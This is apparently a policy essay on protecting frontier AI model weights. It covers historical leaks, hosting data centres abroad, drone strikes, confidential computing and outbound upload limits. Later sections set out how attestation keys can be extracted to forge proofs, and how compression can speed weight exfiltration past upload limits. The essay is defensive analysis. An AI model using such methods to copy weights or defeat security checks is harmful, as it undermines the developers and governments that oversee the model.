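In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop uranium centrifuges together, through a company called Urenco. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through thousands of them. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or, with more passes, material for bombs.

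In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. Khan had clearance only for less sensitive work, but within days his employer took him to the enrichment plant at Almelo. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. That autumn he spent 16 days at Almelo translating design papers for advanced German centrifuges into Dutch.

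Frits Veerman, a colleague of Khan's, became suspicious and warned his superiors, who eventually moved Khan to other work in October 1975. In December Khan flew to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that made the parts, and he stayed there. The list may have been nearly as valuable as the designs, because Pakistan could order from the same suppliers. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so it could watch him. If so, the Dutch let a suspect go partly because an ally asked them to.

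West Germany thus lost some of its best designs through a Dutch subcontractor it had not chosen and could not supervise. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had never properly received the summons.

Urenco's governments offered later partners less access to its technology. The company opened a plant in New Mexico in 2010, and France began using the same centrifuges in its own plant soon afterwards. Both countries took the centrifuges as "black boxes". Their operators can run the machines, but only the manufacturer's cleared staff may see inside. France accepted this even though its nuclear company had bought half of the manufacturer. Urenco also had commercial reasons to protect its designs, so Khan's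 theft was probably not the only cause. But the arrangement shows that even a nuclear-armed partner may agree to use a technology without learning how to make it.

### The F-35 fighter

The F-35 is an American stealth aircraft that eight other countries helped to pay for. They joined the development phase at three levels.

| Level | Partners | Contribution to development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United Kingdom | About $2 billion |
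| 2 | Italy, Netherlands | About $1 billion and $800 million |
| 3 | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway, Turkey | Roughly $110 million to $175 million each |

Partners that paid for a higher level of participation in the F-35 programme got more influence over the design and more staff in the programme office, but not full access to the technology. In 2009 the United States confirmed that no partner would receive the source code for the aircraft's software, not even Britain, which had threatened to pull out over the issue in 2006. Partners' companies could compete for contracts to make parts, so technical data spread through a long chain of suppliers.

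Hackers targeted the F-35's suppliers. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the aircraft's design and electronics, some of it through contractors' networks. They apparently did not reach the most sensitive data, which was kept on computers with no internet connection. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had lived in Canada, pleaded guilty to helping hackers in China steal data on American military aircraft. The F-35 was among their targets. Su knew the industry, so he could tell the hackers whose files to look for and which ones were worth taking.

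In 2016 someone broke into an Australian aerospace engineering firm and stole about 30 gigabytes of data, including files on the F-35. The firm had about 50 people, and one person looked after all its computers. An official from Australia's signals intelligence agency said the following year that the intruder had exploited a flaw that could have been fixed a year earlier, and that some of the firm's internet-facing services still accepted "admin" as both username and password. The government described the data as commercially sensitive but not classified, and did not publicly name a culprit. The firm was several contracts removed from the Australian defence ministry, so officials knew little about its security. The Pentagon now requires suppliers that handle sensitive data to meet set security standards, and has begun to make many of them prove that they do before they can win a contract.

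Turkey lost its place in the F-35 programme, although no one has shown that it leaked anything. It had bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system, and the United States removed it within a week of the first parts arriving in July 2019. American officials feared that if the two operated side by side, the Russian radar would collect data that could be used to recognise the F-35, and that Russian technicians would have access to that data.

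Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the F-35, and the Pentagon expected to spend over $500 million on replacing them after Turkey was removed from the program. The removal still worked as a security measure, because the aircraft built for Turkey were still in the United States and Turkey could not finish one alone. Removing a member would not offer the same protection in a joint AI project that gives each member the weights, because every member would have a complete copy from the first day.

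### Five Eyes

Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of an agreement that the United States and Britain signed in March 1946 to share intercepted communications and the methods of collecting and decoding them. Congress still cut Britain off from atomic secrets a few months later.

Insiders in most of the member countries have betrayed the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Geoffrey Prime, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, spied for the Soviet Union for most of the 1970s. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in 2007 and sold secrets from the five countries' shared computer network for more than four years. Edward Snowden, an American contractor, gave journalists a vast collection of files in 2013, and British officials later counted about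 58,000 British intelligence documents in one set that police seized. Jack Teixeira, a junior member of an American air force reserve unit, posted secret documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. The biggest known leaks have come from the United States, the alliance's leading member, although people usually worry about its partners.

Allies have sometimes punished a partner for a leak. In 1948 the United States stopped sending classified information to Australia after decoded Soviet messages revealed a leak there. Australia created a security service the next year, with British help, and the United States gradually resumed sharing. This is probably the clearest case of a leading state using access to make an ally improve its security.

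The alliance limits the damage by not sharing everything. An agency can divide a report with a "tearline" and write a less sensitive version below it for wider release. CSIS's *The Case for Cooperation*, an American think tank's study based on about 40 interviews, calls tearlines essential but too laborious for the volume of data that agencies now handle. It also warns that joint operations double the risk of a breach, which is almost exactly what the formula for combined leaks gives for two partners with equally small, independent risks.

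Even so, CSIS recommends more sharing, because neither country could replace what it gets from the other at the same cost. Some veterans of GCHQ and its American counterpart, the NSA, said they had been closer to each other than to other agencies in their own countries. Five Eyes can survive a bad leak every few years partly because much intelligence loses its value quickly and an agency that loses one source can often find another. A project whose main asset is a single file would have more trouble surviving such leaks.

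### Why CERN and ITER can be open

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has almost none of these problems because little of its research is secret. Its founding convention of 1953 requires it to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or make them generally available.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has China, Russia and the United States among its seven members. Each member makes some of the components and has a right to the knowledge the project produces. Western governments still classified some fusion research in 1956, when the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov surprised an audience at Harwell by describing his country's work. They released most of it within about two years, having found that controlled fusion was very hard and that their reactor experiments were of little use for weapons.

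CERN and ITER can be open only because they keep military work out. A frontier AI project couldn't easily do this, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws can also help an attacker exploit them. The two organisations are useful examples of how countries can divide costs and contracts, but they had little need to solve the security problem.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

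All of these thieves needed more than the information they stole. The Soviet Union tested its bomb more than four years after Fuchs described the American design in detail. Khan left the Netherlands in 1975, and Pakistan needed years to get its centrifuges working. Someone who steals drawings of the F-35 still has to make the engines, the coatings and the electronics. But a thief with a frontier model's weights and enough chips might be running the model within days, and it would work exactly as well as the original.

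A thief also wouldn't have to understand a model to steal its weights, whereas ignorance limited what some workers on the bomb project could give the Soviets. A Soviet official once asked Greenglass for a formula about the explosives in the bomb, and he couldn't supply it because he was not a scientist. The Joint Committee thought the average worker on the project lacked the education to help Russia much, however disloyal he was. But a technician with the right permissions could copy a model's weights as well as the person who designed it.

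Belfield argues that nuclear arrangements are more appealing as models for AI because frontier training depends on scarce chips and on sites too big and expensive to hide. He adds that better algorithms, or training spread over many smaller sites, would weaken his case. The nuclear comparison also applies better to stolen methods than to stolen weights, since a rival who has only the methods must still build a training cluster, much as Kurchatov had to build reactors.

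The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Western allies controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and that the shortage significantly hampered Soviet scientists working on the bomb. But uranium turned out to be fairly common once countries looked for it, and the Soviet Union found large deposits in East Germany. Chips are harder to obtain because a country can't mine them, though it can smuggle them or learn to make its own.

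A stolen AI model loses its advantage as open models catch up, whereas the design that Fuchs gave away in 1945 would still make a working bomb today. Stolen weights are also quicker to check. Soviet scientists put great effort into verifying Fuchs's figures, but a thief can find out what a model can do by running it. A leader as suspicious as Beria might still hesitate, but only because the model could contain hidden triggers.

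American officials overestimated how long their nuclear lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project and knew more of its secrets than anyone, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to Gordin, people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates, and none of the estimates he examined explicitly allowed for spies. Groves was right that uranium and industry would be the main obstacles, but he underestimated how much Stalin would make his country sacrifice to overcome them.

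## Putting frontier data centres on an ally's territory

Britain contributed scientists and uranium ore to its atomic partnership with the United States, whereas most of the countries that now want American AI companies to build on their territory offer land, electricity and quick permits. The company gets a site sooner than it might at home, but the site is within reach of the host state's army, courts and intelligence service.

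### Why companies build abroad

The financial case depends mostly on how soon a site can start operating. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' data centre model, a 100-megawatt American site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a year's delay postpones about $2.4 billion of revenue. The owner still collects most of that revenue eventually, but money received later is worth less, and the money already spent on construction earns nothing in the meantime. The other outside costs in the model matter less.

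| Change | Cost over the life of a 100-megawatt American site |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | about $178 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 per cent of it | $172 million |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

The United Arab Emirates builds data centres about two months faster than the United States and 20 months faster than Germany. Emirati officials can order state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, while American developers must deal with several utilities, grid operators, regulators and landowners. Even so, the lifetime value of an Emirati site in the model is only 3.5 per cent higher than that of an American one. If American projects sped up by nine months, the United States would overtake the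 Emirates.

These build times are rough medians that don't account for the search for land, the first planning approvals or the war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a short war, with six months of delay and some extra construction and insurance costs, would put returns in the Emirates 1.7 per cent below those in the United States, while a long war would put them 7.8 per cent below and drop the Emirates to sixth of the ten countries studied. A 100-megawatt site is also too small to train a frontier model, so the figures are more useful for explaining why a company would run its models abroad than why it would train them there.

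### What the host state controls

In August 2026 Brookings researchers set out four risks of building frontier data centres overseas: theft or sabotage on site, the host state's legal powers, dependence on the host, and physical attack. Their paper is the first in a nine-month series and consists mostly of questions for the later papers. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funds the project. Brookings says its publications represent only their authors' views, but Google has an interest in the outcome, since it is one of the biggest American cloud companies and the researchers expect the risks to depend partly on whether an American or a foreign cloud company runs a site.

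Spies could reach the model weights in a data centre abroad in much the same ways as in Texas, but a host government can give them access in several of those ways. Replacement servers pass through its customs. Its citizens guard the gate, repair the cooling and connect the power, and the company may need its police to check these workers' backgrounds. Besides theft, the Brookings researchers worry about sabotage and about intruders who stay inside the system to watch its users or manipulate the model.

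The host can also gain access lawfully, because it can claim authority over machines on its territory. The operator's home state can claim authority over the same machines because the operator is one of its companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) draws on public reports of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects by number but 48 per cent by value, and 56 per cent by value of those that reportedly involved AI. These shares are approximate, because no operator could be identified for 36 per cent of the total value and data collection stopped in 2024, before the largest Gulf deals.

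This legal claim gives the United States a means of reaching machines abroad, which disappoints a host that built its data centres to become independent. But the claim doesn't guarantee control. A company that receives conflicting orders will probably obey whichever government can hurt it more, which is likely to be the host if its police are at the door with a warrant.

Close allies use such powers on American companies too. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from Britain, after the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered the company to create a way for it to access users' encrypted files. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, though British media later reported a new order limited to British users. The dispute was about customers'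 files, and different laws might apply to a model's weights. The secrecy is more worrying for an AI developer, because British law forbids a company to reveal such an order without permission. A developer that received one might not be free to warn its own government.

Dependence builds up more slowly. If much of America's AI industry came to rely on foreign sites, the hosts could use that reliance as leverage in a trade dispute or a crisis. The Brookings researchers compare this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though they doubt that data centres will become so concentrated. They add that the United States might end up promising to defend the countries that host its clusters. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a host could probably cause real harm if it could credibly take even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute offline.

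This sort of leverage may not be as hard to undo as Brookings expects. Brookings cites the high cost of moving, but about 80 per cent of the cost of a data centre is computer equipment, which owners replace every three to six years. A company that falls out with its host can therefore put its next generation of chips elsewhere, provided it finds a site with enough power.

### The strikes of March 2026

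On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, during Iran's retaliation for American and Israeli air strikes. Amazon said drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it (Chan 2026, in *Iran's revenge*). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and in some places water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region suffered outages.

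Iran gave a reason for only one of the three. Its Fars news agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role such centres play in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). This is slightly at odds with Amazon's account, which says that Bahrain was the only place the drone missed. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any military computing.

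Iran's Revolutionary Guard has since claimed more than once to have destroyed Amazon's facilities in Bahrain. Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reports that the Guard gave a series of assassinations as its reason for one claimed strike. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that its reason for another, in July 2026, was an American attack on a nuclear power plant under construction. Amazon's status page did not confirm the July strike.

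The damage from March disrupted Amazon's services for much longer than an ordinary outage. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported at the end of April that Amazon expected repairs to take several more months. Its services in the region were still disrupted in September. Amazon groups its data centres so that others nearby can take over if one fails, but there may not be enough spare capacity when several fail together. It told customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

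Guards, fences and cameras protect a data centre against people on the ground but not against drones. A drone doesn't have to hit the computers to shut a site down. Sam Winter-Levy, one of the three researchers behind the Carnegie model, told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline.

The confusion after a drone strike might help someone steal a model's weights. A damaged site needs outside contractors and replacement parts quickly, and staff under pressure may let people in without the usual checks. There is no public evidence that anyone took advantage of this in the Gulf.

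### A rival in the next rack

Other companies may also have access to the building. In colocation, several companies rent space for their own machines in one data centre and share its power, cooling and network connections. In the Lawfare article *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) argue that a Chinese company does not need to hack an American one if it can rent the space next to it. Its technicians could plant a surveillance device nearby or swap a component for one that sends data elsewhere. They might attract little attention, since short-term local contractors replace servers in these buildings all the time.

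An American company could plausibly share a data centre in Southeast Asia with a Chinese one without knowing it. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions on data centres in the region, and American companies are looking for space in the same markets. Vacancies are close to zero, so tenants have little choice, and landlords rarely advertise who else is on the floor.

Shah and Feldman report that colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres but only about a fifth of their computing capacity. The share of capacity matters more for frontier AI, because a large training cluster fills whole buildings and leaves little room for other tenants. They raise the possibility that an American company could train its most advanced model inches from a Chinese tenant, but do not name a place where this has happened. A small site in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur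 that only runs models is more likely to share a floor with other tenants.

The article's only real case is a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency mine in Wyoming, which American officials shut down in 2024 because they worried it could spy on a nearby nuclear missile base. Shah and Feldman don't name any tenant that has stolen data from another. Some of the weaknesses they list apply to cloud services rather than colocation. For example, flaws in the software that divides one computer among several customers are a danger when customers share a machine, but colocation tenants usually bring their own.

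They have described a way for spies to get in, but nobody outside the industry can say how often it is used. At a minimum, they advise companies that handle frontier AI to find out who their neighbours are, which is easy enough to be worth doing anyway.

Chinese AI models also run on American chips in data centres with no Chinese tenants. Bresnick (2026) reports in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model to their customers. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, so much of this traffic runs on them. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so Amazon can run the model without giving Chinese engineers access to its data centres. Bresnick's concern is about markets, because a country that hosts American data centres may still end up using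 Chinese models in them, which Washington hoped its exports would prevent.

### The Gulf projects

During a visit to the region in May 2025, President Trump announced AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Emirati plan was a ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of capacity, the largest outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it and operate it with American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. The partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

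Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. A data-centre tenant would normally want to keep its landlord well away from the local intelligence services, but that will be hard to arrange with G42.

In return for American technology, the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States. It also promised strict measures to stop anyone diverting the technology. The two governments would tighten checks on customers, and only large American cloud companies and approved providers could use the computing power. These promises are mainly meant to keep chips and computing time away from China, which is a separate problem from keeping a model's weights away from the host country.

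The United States later allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* was still urging the department to publicise them. Until it does, outsiders can't judge whether the requirements would stop a spy. This matters to other countries because CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* suggests that the two Gulf deals could become prototypes for later ones.

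The 35,000 approved chips are few compared with the plans. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, runs an estimated 100,000 chips of a slightly older type on a little over 200 megawatts. At the same power per chip, the approved chips would use about a third of the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi.

By December 2026, G42's data centre company, Khazna, had finished the two buildings that will hold those 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, also reported that the buildings were finished.

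The rest of the campus may differ greatly from the original design. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed its previously undisclosed location on a map. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Six people told Reuters that the Emirates was revising its plans, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The single campus would probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground, with air defences and perhaps with the most sensitive data stored inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

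Spreading data centres across several sites is sensible protection against missiles, since no single strike could destroy everything, but it gives spies more opportunities. Each new site needs its own guards, technicians and network links, and a site that serves the same model holds another copy of the weights. Underground halls may partly make up for this, because they have fewer entrances and rock blocks radio signals leaking from the equipment.

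The Saudi project seems to be at an earlier stage. Humain plans more than six gigawatts of capacity and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September 2026, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business publication الاقتصادية. The company says it is on schedule despite the war. It had earlier announced plans to acquire 600,000 Nvidia chips in a partnership with Elon Musk's xAI, according to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 and HUMAIN Secure US Approval for Advanced Nvidia AI Chips*. The 35,000 that Washington approved would be about 6 per cent of that number.

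### Britain or Norway instead

Britain and Norway belong to NATO, whose members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia had such a treaty with the United States when Trump announced the deals. Firing missiles at a data centre in Norway would therefore be a far more dangerous step than firing them at one in Bahrain.

A treaty helps much less against sabotage that the attacker can deny. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held aid and equipment for Ukraine, and a court later found that they had acted for Russia's Wagner group. In April 2025 someone took control of a dam in western Norway and left a valve open for four hours. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers.

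Building in Britain also takes about a year longer than in the Emirates. If a year of delay costs a British site roughly what it costs an American one, choosing Britain over the Emirates costs about half a billion dollars for every 100 megawatts. That is a large premium for security, but a war that delayed Emirati projects by a year would eliminate most of it. The British government hopes its "AI Growth Zones" will speed up grid connections by up to five years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues did not model Norway, but they list it among the Nordic countries that have offered some mix of lightly taxed energy, faster permits and investment in the grid.

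Both countries already exchange highly classified information with the United States, so their governments have vetted staff and agreed rules for handling secrets. Neither has the kind of close ties with China that Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry about in the Gulf. But these advantages mostly help against outsiders. An ally with an excellent intelligence service can do more to protect a site, but could also get into it more easily itself.

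### When allies spy on each other

Allies spy on each other, and sometimes on each other's leaders. In October 2013, after Der Spiegel asked about evidence it had found, the German government said it had information that American intelligence might have monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. The White House replied that the United States was not monitoring her communications and would not do so in future, but did not say whether it had in the past. German prosecutors opened an investigation and closed it in 2015 because they couldn't prove the allegation in court.

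In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that the NSA had used a partnership with Denmark's military intelligence service to spy on politicians and officials in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway between 2012 and 2014. The spying was done through Danish internet cables.

Merkel said that spying among friends was unacceptable, but German media reported in 2014 that her own foreign intelligence service had picked up at least one phone call by Hillary Clinton while Clinton was the American secretary of state. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that Britain's GCHQ had broken into Belgacom, Belgium's main telephone company, by infecting its engineers' computers. An attacker seeking model weights might well start with a data centre's engineers too.

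Allies have also spied to get technology. Pierre Marion, who ran France's foreign intelligence service in the early 1980s, later acknowledged setting up a branch to collect industrial secrets, including from American companies. Reuters revealed in 2019 that the United Arab Emirates had built up its hacking ability by hiring former American intelligence staff, and that some of their targets were Americans. In 2021 three of those staff agreed to pay the American government nearly $1.7 million to avoid prosecution.

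Suppliers can also abuse their position. For decades the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, at first together with West German intelligence. The two services rigged many of the machines so they could read the messages, and some of the buyers were allies. This precedent gives a host state reason to be cautious about letting an American company install sealed computers for its ministries.

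These cases show that an alliance alone doesn't stop governments from spying on each other, and that the penalty for getting caught is usually small. Germany and the United States, for example, went on sharing intelligence after the Merkel affair. None of the cases involved an AI model, however. Most involved reading messages, which an intelligence service can do for years without changing anything the victim owns.

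A host would have more to lose by stealing a frontier model, since the United States could stop sending it chips and new models. But the chips needed to run the stolen model would already be on its territory, an advantage most thieves lack.

### Keeping training at home

Supporters of building with partners think that refusing would also carry risks. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) warns that restriction alone pushes allies to look for other suppliers, while China invests in chips that could one day meet that demand. It recommends working with Australia and Britain through AUKUS, their security pact with the United States, to get around power shortages in the United States. It also recommends data centres in the Gulf states, with safeguards to protect the American lead. The strikes on Amazon, which came after the paper was published, strengthen the case for working with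 Australia and Britain but weaken the case for building in the Gulf.

*The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*, a Just Security article by Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026), also proposes global partnerships and urges companies and politicians to rebuild Americans' trust in AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour placing data centres in a wide range of democracies over relying heavily on the Gulf. They point out that the Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

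CNAS would divide sites by type of work, keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and giving other partners computing power below the frontier. Another version would keep all training at home and use foreign sites only for inference. Training can happen almost anywhere, while inference can benefit from being close to users. For most current uses, though, the extra delay from a distant site hardly matters.

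This division would keep training code, private data, failed experiments and unfinished models at home, along with most of the researchers. A thief at a foreign site could copy the model that customers were using but would learn much less about how to build the next one.

Isolating the training site does not protect the weights of a model in use, because every inference site holds a working copy and has to accept traffic from customers. A company will usually want several inference sites. If each of ten had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10 per cent. Encrypted memory and sealed machines might lower the risk at each site, but the remaining risk would still matter.

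The host country's legal powers could matter more at an inference site than at a training site, because an inference site handles customers' questions and documents. Even a host government with no interest in the model's weights might want to know what a neighbouring country's ministry was asking the model.

The division helps more with dependence and physical attack. If one host country becomes uncooperative or a drone hits a site's cooling system, a company with many inference sites can send requests elsewhere, provided it has spare chips. Amazon's customers could move to other regions after the strikes in the Gulf for the same reason. Losing the only cluster large enough for the next training run would set a developer back much further, even if copies of its work survived.

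The boundary between the two kinds of work is also hard to maintain. Reinforcement learning, for example, requires a model to produce large numbers of answers that a program or another model can score. Producing these answers is inference, and a developer can do it in a different building from the one where it updates the weights. The Brookings researchers therefore class inference for research, along with training, as the most sensitive work. A company that built abroad because it was short of electricity at home would be tempted to use its foreign chips this way, which would put an unreleased model in another country.

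A developer could limit its losses by running only smaller or older models abroad, which is close to what CNAS suggests for most partners. Hosts may not accept this. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. The Emirates could use those models remotely from data centres in Texas, but the United States could then cut off access without having to act on Emirati territory.

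## Technical protections for computing that several states share

Moving the machines that run a model from Texas to Abu Dhabi makes the Emirates less dependent on the United States, but it could let the host copy the model's weights. Engineers have proposed several ways to let a partner use or even own such machines without being able to copy the model. Those available today work fairly well against a dishonest technician or a hacker abroad, but much less well against a government that controls the building.

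### Confidential computing

Ordinary hardware has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so anyone who controls the machine's software can usually read them. With confidential computing, the hardware also protects the data during the calculation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on current Nvidia chips with an Intel processor. A developer could use it to run a model in a partner's data centre.

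1. The developer encrypts the weights at home and sends the file to the site. The host can copy the file but can't read it.
2. A machine at the site loads the program that will run the model into an isolated area of memory. The processor encrypts this area with keys that the host's own software never receives. The hardware also encrypts data on its way to the AI chips and between them.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program, a short number that would change if anyone altered the program, and signs it. The chip maker vouches for the signing key with a certificate. Engineers call this signed proof an attestation.
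4. The developer's server at home checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the developer approved.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the key to the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the isolated memory. Otherwise it sends nothing.
6. The program decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

The host can switch the machine off, but in principle it can't read the model. If the partner's experts have examined the approved program and found that it doesn't record users' questions, they can also use the proof to check that the machine is running only that program.

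Asad and Grunseid found that the protection slowed inference by 1 to 3 per cent on well-configured machines and training by 10 to 13 per cent, although poor configurations lost 30 to 40 per cent of their speed. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, and they assumed that it was secure. They also tested only one machine, with eight AI chips, so their figures don't show how much protecting the links between thousands of machines would slow a frontier training run.

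Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential inference into regular service, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. The agenda reports that a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and working systems, and that chips from different makers have no common standard for proving that they are secure. Most of the effort so far has gone into inference, though training code and unfinished models need protection just as much.

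### Why the host can still get in

The arrangement depends on keeping the key that signs the proof secret. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, first disclosed in 2025, that extracts such a key from an Intel server with all its security updates installed. The researchers used a device that sits between the processor and its memory and observes the encrypted traffic. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but this team built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. With the stolen key they could sign false proofs, and they passed Nvidia's check while running AI work with no protection. A host could use the same method to make an unprotected machine look protected, and the developer's server would then send that machine the key to the weights.

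Intel and AMD say they did not design the protection to stop such attacks. They expect customers to trust whoever runs the data centre to guard it. Intel has indicated that no update can repair the memory encryption in its current processors, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Some attacks don't even require physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from AMD's Milan generation of server processors.

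A host state is unusually well placed to exploit these weaknesses. It can take a server to a laboratory, work on it for months and start again with another if it breaks the first. In a building where technicians replace faulty servers every week, the developer might not notice a missing one.

Sakurai's remedy is to prove who manages a machine. The organisation that runs a data centre signs a certificate for the unique number inside each of its processors, and the developer releases keys only to processors with a valid certificate. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests. The check stops a thief from passing off a machine in his own workshop as one in a guarded data centre, but it relies on the organisation to keep intruders away from its machines and not to steal the model itself.

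Confidential computing is therefore more useful to an American company that runs its own guarded site in Norway than to one that hands its model to a host's national champion. A thief would have to get past the company's guards to attack the hardware in Norway, but nobody would stop him at a site that the host runs.

### Limits on outbound data

A developer can also assume that a thief will get into the machines, and try to stop the thief from sending the weights out. This might work because the weights are much larger than the text that users receive. In the illustrative example below, the weights take up two terabytes, and each user receives ten pages of text a day, an assumption taken from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026). Ten pages come to about 30 kilobytes.

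| Limit on outbound data | Time for the weights to leave | Users the site could serve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 3.6 billion |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 360 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 36 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 3.6 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 360,000 |

A research centre or a single ministry could manage with an outbound limit of one megabit per second. A public service with 36 million users would need a hundred times as much, and at that rate an attacker could extract the weights in less than two days. Even this estimate of the bandwidth needed is too low, because it assumes that people use the service evenly around the clock and receive only text. Most people work during the day, and images, speech and large code files take up far more space.

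Brown and colleagues estimate that an attacker could also compress the weights 16 to 100 times if he then trained the model further to repair the damage. At one megabit per second, the transfer would take about 12 days with 16-fold compression and less than two with 100-fold, instead of 185. The 16-fold result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion weights, so it is uncertain how far a frontier model would shrink, but they found signs that larger models compress more easily.

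The defender can also compress the model's answers before they leave the protected site. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests placing copies of a weaker model, one whose theft would matter little, both inside and outside the site. The weaker model predicts what the stronger one will write, and the site sends only enough information to correct the prediction. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests that the most capable model should only answer short questions from a weaker model outside, which then writes the full reply.

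In February 2024, an author at Redwood Research estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to break into the building, and about 60 per cent that they would at least be a useful defence. The author, who was not a security expert, reasoned that a leading model's total output might be roughly as large as the model itself. That now looks optimistic for a popular service. In the example, 36 million users would receive about a terabyte of text a day, which over six months would add up to nearly a hundred times the size of the weights.

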